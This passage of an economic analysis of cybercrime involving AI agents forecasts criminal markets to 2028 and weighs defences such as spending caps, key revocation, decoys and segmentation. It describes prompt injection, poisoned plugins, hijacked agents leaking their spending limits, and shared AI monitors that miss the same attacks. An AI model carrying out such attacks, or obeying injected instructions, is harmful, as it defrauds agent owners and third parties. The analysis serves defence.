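What criminals need to buy also depends on how they choose victims. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which take hardly any more effort as the number of people attacked grows, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to find richer ones. This works only if wealth is concentrated and visible from outside. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so targeted attackers ignore nearly everyone.

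Finding the few targets worth attacking is difficult. In an example from Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. To reach that rate, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. By comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

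Agents relax this limit by making each attempt cheaper. Suppose a successful attack brings in $10,000 and each attempt takes $500 of human work, so one attempt in 20 has to succeed to cover the costs. If agents cut the cost to $50 an attempt, one success in 200 is enough, and the sign needs to be only 50 times as common. At $5 an attempt, it needs to be only five times as common.

AI agents let criminals tailor attacks to victims who were never worth a person's time. In the campaign against online retailers, for example, the agents found a different way into most of the shops. Hilt and McArdle, researchers at the security firm Trend Micro, expect a similar change in frauds where criminals have to talk to thousands of people to find the few who will fall for the story. An AI system can hold all those conversations at once. If they are right, criminals will pay less for help choosing victims,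 which is a large part of what access brokers sell.

### Hijacked agents as a start-up

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as entrepreneurship. It examines what has to exist before a crime can start, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime can grow, what slows its growth, why defenders fail to stop it and what finally limits its size. The table applies these six stages to hijacked agents and the keys they hold, and its answers are inferences.

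| Stage | Stealing agents' keys | Using agents' authority |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Met: many owners store keys as plain text | Partly met: some agents can pay bills or publish software |
| Barriers to entry | Low: free tools and old exploits are enough | Higher: injections often fail, and permissions vary |
| Paths to scale | Stolen cloud accounts help find the next victims | Popular plugins, and products that give every agent the same powers |
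| Bottlenecks | Finding customers for stolen access | Finding people to receive and move money |
| Weak defenders | Owners who leave flaws unrepaired | Owners who set no limit on total spending |
| Saturation | Resale prices fall | Customers hear warnings, and rivals get there first |

Key theft has already reached the scaling stage, as the React2Keys campaign showed. Criminals have barely begun to use agents' authority, and they face an old bottleneck in doing so.

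Criminals also have trouble raising money. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, explains that a malware gang can't attract outside investors and has to fund new products from its profits, which it compares to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Crimes that pay early therefore have an advantage. Almost anyone can start stealing keys, but few criminals can put $50,000 into a prompt injection that pays only after it reaches tens of thousands of agents.

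### Too many attackers for the victims

Low entry costs also limit how much each thief can earn, because only one thief can empty a given wallet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 vulnerable agents each hold $40 and every attacker reaches a random tenth of them.

| Attackers | Total stolen | Average income per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $260,500 | $26,050 |
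| 39 | $393,400 | $10,090 |
| 79 | $399,900 | $5,060 |

If an attack costs each attacker $10,000, newcomers stop arriving once there are 39 attackers. If agents halve the cost, the number rises to 79. About twice as many attackers then steal less than 2% more in total, while owners face about twice as many attempts. Herley and Florêncio warned against judging criminal income from the amount of criminal activity for a related reason. In the Klondike gold rush, over 100,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 found gold, while Seattle merchants sold the prospectors more than $25 million worth of goods.

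The limit is higher for credentials because several thieves can use copies of the same one, although each copy probably sells for less. The limit also rises as businesses deploy more agents. Overcrowding should therefore appear first in thefts where the loot is easy to spend and only one thief can have it.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts in the table are inferences. Growth means a rise in a trade's total income, not necessarily in its number of sellers or sales.

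| Trade | Direction | Confidence | What would reverse the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access brokers | Bulk sales shrink, while exclusive access to valuable targets grows | Moderate | Ordinary access gets dearer even as more of it comes on sale |
| Exploit sellers | Sales for published flaws shrink, and a small rental trade in prompt injections begins | High for exploits, low for injections | Exploits for published flaws still sell for thousands of dollars |
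| Ransomware gangs and affiliates | Merge into small crews that do both jobs, with little change in total income | Low | Attackers without a gang stay below a tenth of Coveware's cases |
| Sellers of stolen AI access | Grow, with thin margins | Moderate | Most criminals switch to open models on rented servers |
| Plugin poisoners | Grow | Moderate | The main directories check plugins and their publishers before listing them |
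| Hosts | Grow slowly | Low | Criminals run most of their agents on victims' machines |
| Negotiators | Shrink as a separate trade | Moderate | Victims pay clearly more often when a person does the bargaining |
| Launderers | Grow | High | Fees fall faster than the sums laundered rise |

Access brokers charge mainly for sorting, and the React2Keys attacker used software to do that work. Buyers with their own agents can do the same, which should push the price of ordinary access below the $439 average of early 2026. But buyers still can't check whether access is exclusive, so brokers trusted to sell it only once should keep their premium.

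The exploit forecast is the easiest to defend, because AI can already reproduce many published flaws for a few dollars each. Sellers of secret exploits for well-defended phones serve governments and should be much less affected. Renting out prompt injections could be profitable in theory, but no known seller has built a lasting business on it.

AI agents could merge the roles of ransomware gangs and their affiliates. *Agentic AI set to turbocharge cybercrime automation* (Mitchell, 2025) reports Trend Micro research suggesting that gangs may need fewer skilled affiliates. An affiliate with good agents may also need less from a gang. In both cases, the same few people would write or choose the ransomware, break in and collect the money. The main evidence against this forecast is that attackers without a gang made up only 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. Victims seem to care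 about the name of the gang they are paying, which software can't supply.

Demand for stolen AI access should rise as more criminals run agents. ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* reports that Trend Micro expects more attacks on cloud and AI systems because criminals can use the stolen capacity to run their own agents. The rising price of stolen AI accounts fits that expectation, although competition from open models should keep profit margins low.

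A poisoned plugin is a steadier source of income than a prompt injection because it stays in place after the agent finishes its task and usually works whichever model the agent runs on. Poisoners will probably sell the credentials they collect more often than the plugins themselves, which would make them suppliers to access brokers. But they depend on a few public directories whose owners could remove a plugin for everyone, so careful screening could shrink the trade quickly.

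*Crime is boring* describes how criminals hand the tedious maintenance that hosting requires to poorly paid contractors, some of whom burn out and close their services. Agents can take over much of this work, so hosts should have lower costs and fewer reasons to quit. But agents can't rent space in a data centre whose owner ignores court orders, which is what customers pay extra for. Hilt and McArdle also predict criminal systems that spread across hijacked servers and rebuild themselves when defenders remove some of those servers. Criminals who can run such systems will need less paid hosting.

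Negotiators could lose work to programs like one that researchers at Hilt and McArdle's company built as a demonstration. It sorted data stolen in ransomware attacks, picked out valuable targets and wrote extortion emails to executives that quoted their own companies' files. The sorting had taken people weeks. DragonForce charges a high fee for similar help, so a rival has plenty of room to undercut it. Human negotiators will probably keep the largest cases, because raising a $2 million ransom by 5% brings in another $100,000.

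### Why launderers should gain most

Launderers provide bank accounts, cash and people willing to handle both, which are the things agents are worst at supplying. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $10 billion of cryptocurrency in 2020 and $82 billion in 2025, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Chinese-language networks handled an average of $44 million a day in 2025. Bloomberg Government reports that these networks now use nearly 1,800 wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier.

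The size of the business is uncertain. TRM, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, puts the Chinese networks at more than $100 billion, according to a Senate Banking Committee advisory. That is six times Chainalysis's figure for the networks and more than its total for all laundering, so the two firms must be counting different things. Some of the reported growth may also come from better tracing.

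Specialists still handle money laundering. TodayOnChain lists six kinds of service within the Chinese laundering networks, including brokers, teams of money mules, informal currency dealers and gambling operations. CoinGeek notes that criminals have moved away from large cryptocurrency exchanges. Chainalysis thinks this may be because exchanges can freeze funds.

The networks have also partly solved the problem of cheating. Launderers advertise on "guarantee" platforms, which hold a customer's money until the launderer has done the job. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) describes one that had processed at least $24 billion since 2022. Most of that was presumably customers' own money passing through. But if sellers kept only 1% of it, they earned $240 million, 16 times the minimum that van Wegberg and colleagues estimated for all cybercrime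 sales on the eight marketplaces they studied.

In September 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi, obtained a warrant for its Telegram channels and seized $52.8 million from wallets connected to it. The seizure was about 0.2% of what Xinbi had processed, so losing the channels probably hurt Xinbi more. When such a platform closes, its customers must deal directly with strangers again, and q in the buying rule rises. Chainalysis says the networks have kept adapting to enforcement, which suggests the rise is usually temporary.

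### One person, many specialists or a few platforms

These forecasts could add up to three quite different criminal economies.

In one possible outcome, a single person with agents replaces the gang. Trend Micro calls this "cybercrime-as-a-servant", with a central program that assigns work to agents instead of human subcontractors. The best argument for it comes from Coase. Every human partner wants a share and may cheat or talk to the police, and an operator working without partners avoids these problems. The retail campaign showed that one operator's agents can already find flaws, break in and steal cards using free tools. This outcome becomes more likely if capable models stay easy to get and if agents hold more cryptocurrency, which a thief can take without a money mule. It is less likely where the thief needs a buyer for the stolen goods, as with stolen cards.

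Alternatively, specialists could survive by selling to people who run agents. As agents make technical skill less scarce, more of the money should go to whoever controls what is still scarce, mainly launderers but also trusted brokers and hosts beyond the reach of the courts. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* suggests that sellers of criminal infrastructure already capture much of the value. Agents might help these sellers by comparing offers and testing goods for customers who would otherwise be afraid to buy. This outcome depends on cash-out staying difficult and on guarantee platforms being able to reopen after police action.

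Finally, a few platforms may rent out the whole process. Hilt and McArdle forecast marketplaces for criminal agents in the medium term and, later, criminal businesses that run independently of the people who built them. The strongest reason to expect such platforms is that exploits, prompt injections and ways around safeguards now stop working quickly, and one team can replace them for thousands of customers. Beginners, who have gained little from AI tools so far, could also use these platforms. Anonymous markets offer a precedent. According to Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, later research by van Wegberg and colleagues found that a few versatile sellers took most of the turnover on those markets.

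A platform whose agents could reliably turn victims into money would have little reason to share access to them. The Storm botnet's operators apparently kept their pharmacy spam for themselves, and Herley and Florêncio's "Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" makes the same point about stolen accounts. Renting out access makes sense when the owner can break into more systems than they can cash out, or wants customers to take the risk of arrest. A large platform would also be an obvious target for the police.

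Trend Micro's researchers differ on how fast the change will come. In a November press release (Trend Micro, 2025), Ryan Flores predicted that cybercrime would turn from a service trade into a fully automated business during 2026, with agents finding weaknesses, exploiting them and making money from them without human input. By early December 2026, criminals' agents had found and exploited weaknesses at dozens of companies, but people still gave the orders, and no documented case shows agents completing the cash-out. McArdle's expectation of slow, steady automation fits this record better. Hilt and McArdle also think a sudden rush is possible once a leading gang proves that agents are profitable, as happened when cryptocurrency made ransomware profitable. Ransomware gangs have a motive to try agents because a shrinking share of victims pay ransoms.

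The most likely outcome through the end of 2028 seems to be that specialists survive, but with fewer technical trades between the break-in and the launderer. This is closer to the Vibercrime scenario of Hughes and colleagues than to their Stand-Alone Complex. One-person operations should do best at stealing computing time and emptying wallets. Platforms will probably rent out parts of the process, such as fresh prompt injections, well before they rent out all of it. This forecast depends heavily on how businesses let their agents pay. If many agents can send cryptocurrency without a person's approval, thieves will need far less help, and one-person operations will become the more likely outcome.

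## Which joint defences would make attacks on agents pay less?

Owners can make one-person crime less profitable by restricting how their agents may pay. But each owner bears the full cost of a precaution, while much of the benefit goes to other people the same criminal would have attacked. Economists worked out the consequences of this mismatch for airlines and computer networks long before companies had agents.

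### Why each defender spends too little

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider two airlines that each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens checks the bags it takes in from its own passengers, but not those transferred from the other. Two companies whose agents read each other's messages are in a similar position.

In the paper's numerical example, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing a disaster for itself and a 10% chance of causing one for the other firm. If we read the paper's figures as dollars, a disaster costs $1,000 and protection costs $185. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

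| | The other firm protects itself | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects itself | $185 | $285 |
| This firm does not | $200 | $280 |

A firm that protects itself when its neighbour does not has an expected cost of $285, which is $185 for protection plus $100 of risk from the neighbour. If neither firm protects itself, each has an expected cost of $280, which is its own $200 risk plus only $80 from the neighbour, because a second disaster adds nothing to the first. A firm therefore does best to copy its neighbour. Two unprotected firms could each cut their cost to $185 if both bought protection, but neither gains by buying it alone.

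Computer networks are worse, because one infected machine can infect all the others. With n firms and the same figures, the most a firm will pay for protection when nobody else has any is

200 × 0.9^(n−1)

This comes to $180 for two firms, $77 for ten and about $1 for fifty. With two firms, a fine of just over $5 would make both protect themselves, but with fifty the fine would have to be about $184.

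Early joiners can reduce the need for fines. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, set out conditions under which some firms' investments lead the rest to invest. If protection cost $100 in the network of fifty, a firm would join once six or fewer others were unprotected.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a bleaker conclusion, that institutions whose agents can pass a compromise to one another will take too little precaution. In their model, the harm from separate break-ins adds up, so a firm's own precautions are worth the same whatever its neighbours do. The firm counts the harm that comes back to it but ignores the harm it passes on. Suppose a company's agent writes to 20 customers, each with a 5% chance of catching the compromise and no way to spread it further. Each break-in at the company then causes one more on average, and the company should take twice as much precaution as it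 will choose.

The two models call for different remedies. Firms in Kunreuther and Heal's model may only need to agree to act together. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each firm is already doing what suits it best, so the firms have no better outcome to agree on. Someone must cut the connections between them or impose a minimum standard, which should be higher for firms that can reach many others.

Which model fits agents probably depends on what the criminal takes. Only one thief can empty a wallet, so Kunreuther and Heal's assumption is reasonable there. Several thieves can run up bills on the same stolen key, which is closer to Nagaraj and Lee's assumption.

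### Which part of the profit to attack

We can use the profit equation to compare defences. The invented attack used earlier makes a profit of $120,000 from 20,000 targets. The table shows how much of that profit remains if defenders make a single term in the equation 25% worse for the criminal.

| Term | Measures for agents | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| v, money kept per success | Narrow and short-lived credentials, spending caps, payment delays | $70,000 |
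| p, chance of success | Decoy agents and credentials | $70,000 |
| N, targets reached | Shared warnings, cancelling leaked keys, central fixes, segmentation | $80,000 |
| c, cost per target | Customer checks by companies that resell model access | $110,000 |
| F, fixed cost | Removing attack material from open models | $112,500 |
| E, expected punishment | Police action | $117,500 |

The order depends on the invented figures, and a 25% change is easier to achieve for some terms than for others. But the table shows why defences that affect every victim can reduce attackers' profits more than a large increase in startup costs.

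### Making each success worth less

Narrow credentials limit what a hijacked agent can do. Nagaraj and Lee find that removing a dangerous permission both makes the harm less likely and gives attackers less reason to try. In their model the two effects are equally strong, so halving an agent's ability to do irreversible damage cuts the expected rate of such damage to about a quarter of what it was.

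Payment delays give owners time to notice a theft. If an owner has a 20% chance of noticing a false payment each day, a three-day delay stops about 49% of false payments. Applying that delay to every target in the hypothetical attack would cut the attacker's profit from $120,000 to about $22,000. Delaying only the first payment to a new recipient would spare regular suppliers, but it would not help when a hijacked billing agent persuades customers to pay.

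The best historical evidence for lowering v comes from spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites. They found that a few banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised. ICIR, an internet research centre in California, says one Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the team's purchases. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, and says the cost of switching banks meant spammers rarely did so. Replacing a hijacked computer, by contrast, cost a spammer a few cents.

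Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes a proposal by researchers that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts, as card companies already did for some online gambling. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks involved would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

PayPal tried something similar in 2017 against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that sellers' revenue fell significantly after PayPal closed their accounts, but that they switched to cryptocurrency. The possibility of such a switch is the main objection to relying on payment companies. An agent that pays through a bank benefits from the bank's controls, but one that holds a cryptocurrency wallet needs a delay or limit in the wallet itself.

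Limits on ransom payments are also meant to reduce v. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. The argument for these bans resembles Kunreuther and Heal's, in that paying may help one victim but finances attacks on others.

Victims' growing refusal to pay is the closest thing to a test of a ban on ransom payments. Ransomware gangs earned less per claimed attack in 2025 but claimed more victims, partly because their costs are low. An affiliate who spends $439 per victim on access and keeps $320,000 from a median payment covers the cost of access if about one victim in 730 pays. Labour and laundering costs raise the share of victims who must pay, but a ban would still need very high compliance to make attacks unprofitable. A partial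 ban might also shift attacks to companies it does not cover, and a victim without backups might pay in secret.

### Reaching fewer agents

Providers can cancel stolen keys in bulk. The closest precedent is a purge of fake Twitter accounts. Slides from ICIR describe how researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers and wrote software to recognize others registered from the same templates. They found millions of these accounts and worked with Twitter to check the results. Immediately after the purge, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were suspended on delivery, but two weeks later 50% were.

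Sellers did not change their prices after the purge, but fewer of the accounts they sold worked. If nearly all accounts had worked before, the cost of a working one rose tenfold, then fell to about double its original level after two weeks. The purge therefore still had some effect, but sellers had found a way to replace much of their stock.

The same approach could work for agents' keys. GitHub already scans public code for leaked credentials and notifies the companies that issued them, which can cancel them. When investigators recover a thief's files, as they did after React2Keys, providers could cancel every key in them at once. They would not need to wait for owners to act, which is a major advantage over cleaning infected computers. Vu and colleagues cite research showing that millions of machines still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders took over its control system.

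The main objection is the harm from mistakes. The Twitter software was right for 99.9942% of the accounts it flagged and wrong for about 58 per million. Wrongly suspending a social media account is a nuisance, but cancelling the wrong key could stop a company's agents from taking orders.

Shared warnings let other owners block an attack before it reaches them, and a provider that receives them can fix a shared model for everyone. Their value depends on how different the monitors are. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that if N monitors have equally large errors and a correlation r between them, averaging their readings leaves this fraction of one monitor's error variance:

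r + (1 − r) / N

If monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors leaves 37% of a single monitor's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves just over 30%. Ten companies that watch their agents with the same AI model may therefore all miss the same attack. Adding monitors that look at different evidence would help more than adding copies of the same monitor.

Segmentation divides agents into groups that cannot pass a compromise to one another. If an outbreak would normally reach 600 of 1,000 connected agents, splitting them into ten equal groups would limit it to about 60. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group still reaches all 600. Segmentation therefore gives almost no protection if every group accepts the same stolen credential.

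Using different models offers less certain protection than segmentation, because attackers can improve an attack until it spreads. In the earlier example of self-copying messages, a mix of models reduced the average number of new hijackings caused by each hijacking to about 0.94. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, making the message only about 7% more effective would start a growing outbreak. Segmentation does not have this weakness, provided the groups are fully separate.

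### Decoys and hidden protection

Decoys lower the average chance of success, p, because attackers waste effort on targets that yield nothing. Li, Liao and Striegel proposed this for botnets in *Botnet Economics* (2008). Defenders would run virtual machines that looked like infected computers, so a customer renting a botnet could not tell how many of its machines would attack. That uncertainty would reduce the profits of both the customer and the botnet's operator.

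Defenders need many decoys if the decoys only waste attackers' effort. In the invented attack, 60% of the 20,000 targets would have to be decoys to reduce the criminal's profit to zero. Defenders need far fewer if the decoys raise an alarm. If one target in 1,000 is a decoy and the criminal attacks in random order, the chance of reaching the break-even point of 5,000 targets without touching one is less than 1%. The alarm helps only if someone recognizes the attack and stops it in time.

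Decoy credentials may be easier to run than decoy agents, because a convincing fake agent needs plausible mail, files and activity. Its owner also pays for warnings that mostly protect other people. The React2Keys attacker's software tested the most valuable secrets first, so a false key that looked valuable would probably have given early warning. But attackers can learn to recognize decoys.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured a benefit of this kind for Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find it after a theft. Thieves cannot see which cars have one. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that after Lojack was introduced, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other trends could have contributed, but the study found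 no appreciable change in other crimes, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation.

In high-crime areas, one more Lojack brought society benefits worth 15 times its cost, but the buyer received less than 10% of them. This is a strong argument for subsidizing hidden protection.

Visible protection can harm people who don't have it. In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack in certain models, and the list of those models was public. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of equipped cars fell by 48% in the states where the system operated. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concludes that the device harms other owners if thieves can tell which cars have it.

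The same choice arises with spending caps. Suppose 70% of the owners in the invented attack set caps that reduce v from $500 to $50. If the criminal can identify the capped agents, he attacks only the other 6,000 and makes $8,000. If he can't, he would waste effort on capped agents and lose $6,000, so he has no reason to launch the attack, and the uncapped owners are protected too. A hijacked agent may reveal its limits when asked, so owners should enforce caps outside the agent and keep the amounts out of its instructions.

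### Raising the attacker's costs

Companies that resell access to models could check who their customers are and look for signs of repeated break-in attempts. The operator of the campaign against online retailers spent more than $7,000 at one such company in four weeks, so the company had a substantial account to examine.

The booter trade suggests that checks would scatter criminals more than stop them. Vu and colleagues describe how Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its booter section in 2016 and banned advertisements. The trade continued on separate Discord and Telegram channels, though customers no longer had a central place to compare sellers. Criminals who fail a reseller's checks can similarly use stolen accounts or run an open model themselves.

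Higher costs for attackers would also protect some victims more than others. Doubling the cost of running the model for each retail breach would hardly matter to someone stealing hundreds of thousands of cards. Mass attacks on households have much smaller margins, so a few extra dollars per target could end them.

Makers of open models can remove attack material before training, which should raise the fixed cost of preparing a model for crime. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

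If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, the removal would raise the average number of attempts per success from 1.10 to 1.23, or about 12%. The predecessor would have averaged three. The removal therefore offset only a small part of what attackers gained from general progress. Criminals can also retrain a downloadable model on the missing material, though this takes money and some skill.

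### What police action has achieved

In the largest study of police action against a criminal service, Vu and colleagues measured the effects of two rounds of domain seizures against booters. The FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters in December 2022 and another 13 domains in May 2023. The study used attack records, visits to the seized sites and messages between sellers and customers.

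| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers that returned | 25 of 48 | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | No clear change |
| Duration | About six weeks at most | Not applicable |

Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the police may deserve less credit than the first column suggests. The second operation had almost no effect, and even if every operation worked as well as the first, police would need nearly nine a year to keep attacks down.

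*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined an earlier FBI operation against 15 booters in December 2018. One seller had prepared for a seizure by registering a spare domain six months in advance. Three days after the seizure, the spare domain was among the million most popular websites, and customers' old passwords still worked there.

After the 2022 seizures, booter operators found it easier to replace their websites than to win back customers. The replacement domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Some sellers gave up, and forum members became more worried about arrest. Britain's National Crime Agency added to their distrust by running fake booters that warned people who registered.

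Operation Cronos, the 2024 police action against LockBit, had a similar result. The gang was back within a week, but its leaked records show that it was still in decline a year later. The damage to its reputation lasted longer than the damage to its servers. Reputational damage matters less to a criminal who works alone with agents and needs no affiliates. Police may do more against such a person by disrupting launderers and card buyers, whom the criminal still has to trust.

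Warnings can be much cheaper than seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people in Britain that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. According to research that Vu and colleagues cite, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere increased, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Similar warnings might deter beginners who are experimenting with hacking agents, but are unlikely to deter experienced criminals such as the retail operator.

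Police continued their campaign against booters with another round of seizures in April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Operation PowerOFF Seizes 53 DDoS* (2026). Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post about Vu and colleagues' findings, proposes the modest goal of making sure the market "never feels stable again". Limiting denial-of-service attacks to committed criminals would count as success, because most customers want an easy service.

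### Will attackers simply move elsewhere?

A defence can reduce crime overall but leave some victims worse off. Nagaraj and Lee examine one such case, in which defenders improve detection and attackers respond by doing more of the harm that nobody can detect in time or reverse.

In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method, which returns D, and an undetectable one, which returns U. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the share of effort that goes to the undetectable method is

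1 / [1 + (D/U)²]

When a detectable and an undetectable method pay equally well, the attacker splits effort evenly between them. If better detection halves the return on the detectable method, the attacker shifts 80% of the effort to the undetectable one. Total harm falls by 21%, but harm from the undetectable method rises by 26%.

This result depends on attackers putting in the same effort after their rewards fall. A saboteur might, but a profit-seeking criminal could quit or choose another crime. In this example, if the number of attackers falls by the same 21% as their takings, the undetectable harm returns to its original level and total harm falls by 38%. Detection is therefore more useful against profit-seeking criminals than it appears when effort is held fixed.

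Nagaraj and Lee calculate that, once attackers are capable enough, defenders should spend nothing on detection and everything on prevention. The calculation uses formulas and figures chosen for illustration, so it is a poor guide to a real budget. Their more useful advice is to remove the ability to do irreversible harm before improving detection of other harm. For agents, this means starting with unlimited cryptocurrency transfers and stored keys that open other systems, since theft of the funds or keys is hard to undo.

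The booter study found that one big seller captured much of the market after the 2018 seizures. After the December 2022 seizures, however, the largest surviving sellers grew no faster than before, and small newcomers accounted for the recovery. New services were easy to start, so attackers did not need to move to an established competitor. Hacking agents that are free to download should make seized services even easier to replace.

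### Who could coordinate a defence?

No single organization controls every term in the profit equation. The table lists the likely coordinators and the measures they could take. The obstacles in the last column are inferences.

| Who | What they could do | What exists in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makers and resellers | Fix shared models, set default caps, check customers | Optional spending caps and some abuse detection | Customers can move to open models or less careful resellers |
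| Cloud and code-hosting companies | Cancel leaked keys and shorten their lifetimes | GitHub's scanning for leaked credentials | Mistakes interrupt customers' work |
| Payment companies and exchanges | Delay or block suspicious payments | Card-network rules, and exchanges that can freeze funds | Some cryptocurrency transfers bypass them |
| Insurers | Require precautions or reward them | Limits on claims for stolen AI use | Each insurer sees only its own customers |
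| Governments | Set minimum standards and pursue criminals | Joint guidance on agents and repeated seizures | Criminals and their servers are often abroad |

Companies and police already cooperate on large cases. Akamai, a company that helps websites withstand attacks, took part in an American-led operation against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, which controlled an estimated one to four million devices. The AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This helps most with attacks that work on different companies' models, because one company's discovery can then protect its rivals' customers.

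Insurers could correct some of the underinvestment in protection, but competition between them makes this harder. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, protection costs a firm $185, but its insurer would offer a discount of only $180 if the neighbouring firm were unprotected, so the firm would refuse. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and give each a $200 discount. Separate insurers could achieve nearly the same result by adopting the same minimum conditions for agents.

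Liability would give firms an even stronger incentive to buy protection. If a firm had to pay for the harm it passed on, it would buy protection in the two-firm example at any price below $300. But liability depends on proving where the harm started. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months to trace the bag carrying the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. A prompt injection may pass through several companies' agents before money disappears, and each company may keep different records or none.

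Industry associations could refuse to deal with unprotected firms. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could reject bags transferred from airlines that do not screen them. Companies could similarly accept messages from other companies' agents only if those agents met a common standard. The rule would punish free riders, but competition authorities might object if large companies used it to exclude smaller ones. Open standards that a small company can afford to meet would reduce that risk.

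Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a victim who reports an attack may alarm customers or invite a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to others. Publishing a prompt injection also gives criminals a working attack until providers block it. Reporting it privately to providers avoids this, but owners of open models then get no warning unless someone passes the report on.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to share details of threats. The act protected companies that did so from some antitrust and liability claims. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025, then renewed it temporarily. That uncertainty gives lawyers at cautious companies another reason to advise against sharing.

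Default settings avoid many of these problems, because a provider can give every customer a spending cap and short-lived keys without negotiating with its rivals. The provider also resembles Kunreuther and Heal's single insurer, because it serves many of the businesses that one customer's carelessness could harm. However, it has less incentive to prevent that harm if customers pay for stolen usage and blame themselves. Making providers pay part of the bill above a default cap would give them a direct reason to set one, and customers who needed a higher limit could still choose it.

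## How could the forecast be checked, and how far can it be trusted?

Nobody knows criminals' total income accurately enough to run the simplest check of the forecast, which would be to see whether that income rises or falls as agents spread.

### Why cybercrime is hard to measure

Most victims of cybercrime never report it. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, but the centre's head has estimated that only 10–12% of American victims came forward in 2016. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) scales American losses up to the whole world by GDP. Its estimate of global losses depends heavily on the reporting rate, falling from about $630 billion if victims report one crime in ten to the FBI to about $70 billion if they report nine in ten.

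A few huge cases also dominate the averages. The Record puts the cost of the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025. A survey's average will be much too high or much too low depending on whether it happens to include such a victim.

Many of the published figures come from security companies, which gain publicity from large numbers. Lukosiute and colleagues found that one vendor published no method for its estimate of $9.5 trillion for 2024. Independent researchers have produced even larger figures. Three models that RAND published in 2018 gave totals between $799 billion and $22.5 trillion, but they estimated what attackers could destroy, including cornfields in one model, and made little or no allowance for how often attacks happen.

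Sources can disagree about the direction of a change as well as its size. Chainalysis found that the median ransom payment rose more than fourfold in 2025, while Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware, found that the median fell.

### An estimate of yearly damage

In a study released by GovAI, an AI policy research organization, Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates before making their own. They count money lost to criminals, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on prevention, but leave out lost business, stolen trade secrets and damage to reputation.

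| Part | Evidence | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies | British government survey of 2,180 businesses | About $200 billion |
| Individuals | Survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 | About $200 billion |
| Prevention | Half of estimated spending on security products and services | About $100 billion |
| Total | 90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion | About $500 billion |

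The business figure starts with the 43% of British businesses that had a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost an average of £8,260. That works out to about $726 for every business in the country, harmed or not. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, multiply by 1.43 million businesses, add the public sector and scale up to the world:

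$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

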